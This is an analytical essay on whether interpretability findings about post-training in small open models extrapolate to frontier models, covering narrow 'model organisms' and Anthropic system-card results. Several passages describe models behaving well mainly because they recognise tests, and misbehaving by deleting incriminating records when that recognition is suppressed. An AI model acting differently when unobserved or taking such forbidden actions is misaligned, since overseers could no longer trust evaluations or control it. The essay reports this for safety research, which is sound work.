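Most of the evidence about how fine-tuning changes models internally comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, a 32-fold range. Laboratories seldom publish the sizes of their frontier models, but one with about a trillion parameters would be about 32 times larger than the largest of these open models. Applying a trend from the open models to it would therefore mean extrapolating over a range as wide, on a log scale, as the one the data cover.

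Suppose a researcher measured how much post-training changed the four OLMo 2 sizes (1, 7, 13 and 32 billion) and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of parameter count. If $n$ points scatter around the line by $s$, the standard error of the line at log-size $x_0$ is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}.$$

The standard error of the fitted line is $0.5s$ in the middle of the data and $2.0s$ at a trillion parameters, where $s$ is the residual standard deviation. With only four points, a 95% confidence interval at a trillion parameters would extend about $8.6s$ on either side of the line. That interval assumes the trend stays straight beyond 32 billion parameters, which the data can't test.

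Parameter count may also exaggerate the gap between small open-weight models and frontier systems. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, slightly more than the 32 billion in the largest OLMo 2 model. Its activation vectors have 7,168 coordinates, compared with 5,120 in the OLMo model. If internal change depends on width, as the theory of lazy training implies, the two models differ by a factor of 1.4. If it depends on how much a model can store, they differ by a factor of about 21. Nobody has established which measure matters for mechanism reuse.

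### Differences other than size

A mixture-of-experts layer has a router that picks a few experts for each token. Fine-tuning can change such a model by altering the experts, or by altering the router so that it picks different experts while their weights stay the same. The router is tiny, so the relative weight change averaged over the whole model would barely reflect this rerouting. Prakash et al., Gupta et al. and Fetterman et al. all traced circuits in dense models, which have no router. Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, writes that mixture-of-experts models need their own analysis.

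Frontier developers also run long reinforcement learning on tasks in which the model writes code, calls tools and takes many steps before it earns a reward. The five reinforcement-learning runs that Shiromani measured were presumably much shorter. Ten times as many training updates would move the weights ten times as far if the updates all point the same way, and about three times as far if they point in random directions. Pretraining text contains few long records of tool use, so a base model may lack some of the mechanisms these tasks need. Chen and colleagues found that for unfamiliar tasks, the weights that looked important before tuning did not reliably predict which weights mattered afterwards.

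Ji and colleagues' elasticity theorem depends on the ratio of pretraining to alignment data, which shrinks as post-training takes a larger share of a developer's compute. A developer with 20 trillion pretraining tokens and 20 billion post-training tokens would have a ratio of 1,000, compared with a million in the earlier example. The theorem also does not cover training on text the model generates itself, as happens in reinforcement learning.

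Synthetic text in pretraining makes base models harder to distinguish from tuned ones. Microsoft trained Phi-1.5, one of the models Xu examined, largely on text written by other models. If such text includes assistants answering and declining requests, the base model can learn part of the refusal behavior before post-training starts. Alignment training would then appear to reuse more of the base model's mechanisms, for reasons unrelated to its size. The Llama-3.1-8B base model gave stock refusals to 21% of harmful prompts, perhaps partly because of chatbot text on the web.

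Schreiber and Goldstein could fine-tune GPT-4o and score its answers, but calculating a weight update or tracing a circuit requires the model's weights, which are closed. Independent evidence about the largest closed models is therefore almost entirely behavioural, and evidence about their internals comes from the companies that sell them.

### What narrowly tuned test models leave behind

Alignment researchers often study "model organisms", which are models they have fine-tuned on one narrow kind of data. They use this method because it takes little compute and produces a model with a known flaw. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 model organisms built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters.

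| What the narrow tuning taught | Number | Starting models |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact, through synthetic documents | 20 | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B |
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | 6 | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Hiding a secret word while giving hints | 6 | Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| Loving cats, through lists of numbers | 1 | Qwen2.5-7B |

The researchers ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through each model before and after its narrow tuning, and recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the results to get a difference vector for each position. They then interpreted the vectors in two ways. One method converts a vector into the tokens it most resembles, and the other adds it to the tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated prompts. For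 the model trained on false facts about baking, the first method's top tokens included "Culinary", and under the second method the model answered a request for a joke with a baking manual.

The tuning had shifted the activations in roughly the same way on every input, including the web text, which had nothing to do with baking. If it had changed the model only on relevant prompts, the average difference would have revealed little about the training data.

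To measure how much the vectors show, Minder and colleagues gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With five further prompts to the models, the agent identified the broad objective for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the readings managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. When the answer had to include specific details, the scores were 30% with the readings and 1% without. Naming the general topic was often enough to count as identifying the broad objective, and another language model did the grading.

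The agent did about as well when Minder and colleagues compared the narrowly tuned model with the original base model, even though that difference also included all the ordinary chat training. They tested this with five false facts in each of two small models. Apparently, a short narrow fine-tuning run can leave traces that are easier to read than those of the developer's entire post-training. They found minimal traces or none from ordinary chat tuning alone, and an intermediate level from tuning on a moderately narrow domain.

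They attribute the shift to overfitting. Every training example shares a theme, so the model can lower its loss by always representing that theme. When they replaced the tuned activations along the difference vector with those from before tuning, loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. Loss on ordinary text fell in Qwen3-1.7B and the Llama model but not in Gemma 3 1B, perhaps because tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that any replacement disrupted the model.

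Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the shift. Adding one part pretraining text to ten parts narrow data reduced the traces considerably, and at equal parts the agent could no longer reliably identify the objective. But the Llama model also learned the false facts less well.

Narrow fine-tuning experiments, including most of the work on emergent misalignment, partly measure how strongly a model overfits to uniform data. A trend with model size in that overfitting may not appear in frontier post-training, which mixes many kinds of example. Researchers who rely on narrow tuning could also underestimate how much broad training changes a model, because changes spread over many behaviours average out when they look for one shared direction. In the study, the choice of model had little effect on the agent's grades, with only Gemma 2 9B scoring somewhat lower, so there is no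 sign that the traces fade between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

### Whether small models differ in kind

Extrapolation fails more badly if the mechanisms themselves change with model size. Xu looked for such a change in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A transformer's unembedding matrix turns the last activation vector into scores for every possible next token. Xu took the 100 directions in activation space that this matrix amplifies most and tested whether they preserve the distances between 1,000 texts' activations better than 100 random sets of 100 directions do. If they do so by a wide margin in a layer, that layer arranges texts largely by what they imply for the next token.

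Every model with at least 12 layers scored far above chance in its middle layers. The score then fell below chance in the 160- and 410-million-parameter models between roughly 65% and 95% of the way through the network, and recovered at the last layer. It stayed positive throughout in models with a billion or more parameters. The small models developed the dip only late in pretraining, while their loss kept improving.

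Xu concludes that scale determines how a model organises its representations, but the evidence that small and large models differ in kind is weaker than this suggests. The Pythia models with the dip have activation vectors at most 1,024 units wide, those without it have vectors at least 2,048 units wide, and none falls in between. The other families Xu tested all have vectors at least 2,048 units wide, so they can't show whether small models in general have the dip. The underlying process, in which the direction of greatest variation turns away from the unembedding's preferred directions, also took place in Pythia-1B, but it didn't push the score below zero. Deleting the top five or ten directions restored a positive score at every layer in all models at least 768 units wide, so the small models among them still had the structure underneath.

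The split also falls at the bottom of the range that matters here. It is a reason to be careful with Billa's Pythia-160m and with the 6- and 30-million-parameter models in the forgetting and long-pretraining experiments, but it is not evidence of a further change between 32 billion and a trillion parameters. *The Geometry of Thought*, a 2026 preprint, compares larger models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and claims that scale reorganises how models represent reasoning instead of merely improving it. A comparison of two sizes can show a difference, but not whether it arises suddenly or gradually.

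Other work finds more continuity across model sizes. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* reports that the dimensionality of the activations collapses, expands, then shrinks again during pretraining, both in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo models from 1 to 7 billion. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble those in a branching tree. Parameter count alone predicted this poorly, and the effect of size depended on the model family, the subject of the prompt and the layer.

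Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model that was very large for circuit work at the time. They chose multiple-choice questions because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't answer them by letter. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the 7B model picked the right letter 26% of the time and the 70B model 68%. The 7B model scored slightly higher, 32%, when they evaluated it on the text of the answers instead, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't match an answer to its label.

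Standard interpretability methods worked on a model with 70 billion parameters. Of its 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. Some of the 45 were heads that attended to the label of the right answer and copied it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues described these heads as identifying the label by its position in the list, but this only partly explained the heads' behaviour when random letters replaced A, B, C and D.

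Someone studying only the 7B Chinchilla would have missed this mechanism. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the ability to answer multiple-choice questions appeared only at larger sizes because such questions are rare in pretraining text, not because the skill needs a large network. Results from later models support this explanation. Mistral-7B's instruct version scored 61% on MMLU in Wang's tests, and Gupta and colleagues found the heads that respond to hints on multiple-choice questions in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The apparent size threshold fell by at least a factor of ten once developers changed the pretraining.

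### What laboratories report about their own models

The most detailed published account of internal change during the training of a frontier model is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. It compares an early snapshot of the model with the final one, using a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active. The changes were minimal on documents like those in pretraining and large on random chat prompts, where they mostly concerned the format of a conversation. On a test of sycophancy, features for factual explanation became more active, which is consistent with the model becoming less inclined to simply agree.

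Minder and colleagues found something similar after ordinary chat tuning in small models, where unrelated web text also showed little or no trace. But Anthropic started from a snapshot taken during training, not from the base model, so any earlier change is missing.

The most consequential change between the snapshots appeared on prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting records that would expose it. Features for fake or suspicious content, machine-generated text and fiction became more active on these prompts. The final model took no harmful action on 100 such prompts, and over 80% of the time it said the situation looked like a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed directions associated with this recognition, the model said so less often and harmful actions rose to as much as 8 or 9%. Suppressing ten random features produced no harmful actions. The previous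 model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts.

Part of the good behaviour therefore depended on the model treating the scenario as artificial. The same interventions affected the early snapshot more than the final model, so Anthropic concludes that later training also improved behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. Suppressing the directions had no effect on harmful actions in a set of prompts about financial crime. If an alignment training run strengthens both some responses to tests and some general restraint, its effect is more than a single gate, even if every feature involved existed beforehand.

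Sonnet 4.5 also provides evidence of reuse. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotions in the model. Anthropic's summary traces these to pretraining, since predicting what an angry customer writes next requires some model of anger. Post-training then taught the model to play an assistant and, according to The Decoder, made emotions such as "broody" and "reflective" more active and intense ones such as "enthusiastic" less active. This is what one would expect if fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing mechanisms. However, a study that follows known concepts can't reveal a mechanism that post-training added, and this limitation also applies to OpenAI's persona features in GPT-4o.

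Later models have continued to recognise tests. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that evaluations and real use appear largely distinguishable in the model's internal representations, though this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

These studies show how one or two large models change internally, which is most useful as a check on predictions from smaller ones. They do not establish a trend with size, because Anthropic does not publish parameter counts and the studies do not apply one recipe to models of several sizes.

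### When an extrapolation is reasonable

A finding from small models is a reasonable guide to a frontier system if it meets four conditions:

1. It holds at several sizes of one model family with the same training recipe, or at many sizes despite different recipes.
2. The measure means the same thing at every size and does not mainly reflect training settings. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a measure that fails this, the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which shifts with batch size.
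3. Its explanation does not depend on something that changes at the frontier, such as expert routing or the share of post-training.
4. Someone has checked it, at least roughly, in a model near the target size.

The finding that base models already recognise harmful requests, but post-training has to build most of the mechanism for refusing them, extends fairly well to frontier systems. Weng and colleagues saw it in all 18 of their model pairs, across different developers' recipes, and their control with unrelated words makes it less likely that a general increase in activation size explains the result. The explanation is that predicting web text rewards recognising harm but seldom rewards declining to help, and more parameters don't change that. Sonnet 4.5 provides a partial check, since a feature for refusals and cautious language had the second-largest rise on one set of tempting prompts.

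Only the direction of that finding carries over to frontier systems. The 18 pairs give no estimate of how large the rise would be at a trillion parameters, and in a mixture-of-experts model the writing might come from a few experts or from a change in routing. Post-training would also have less to build if the pretraining data contain many synthetic refusals.

The claim that post-training moves larger models' weights less extrapolates poorly to frontier scale. A power law fitted to Wang's relative weight changes for the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models predicts a change of about 0.002 at a trillion parameters, while one fitted to the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models predicts 0.09, nearly 50 times as much. The measure also depends on width and on the training recipe, so it fails the second condition. Longer reinforcement learning would probably move a frontier model's weights further,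 and no laboratory has published a closed frontier model's relative weight change to check these predictions against.
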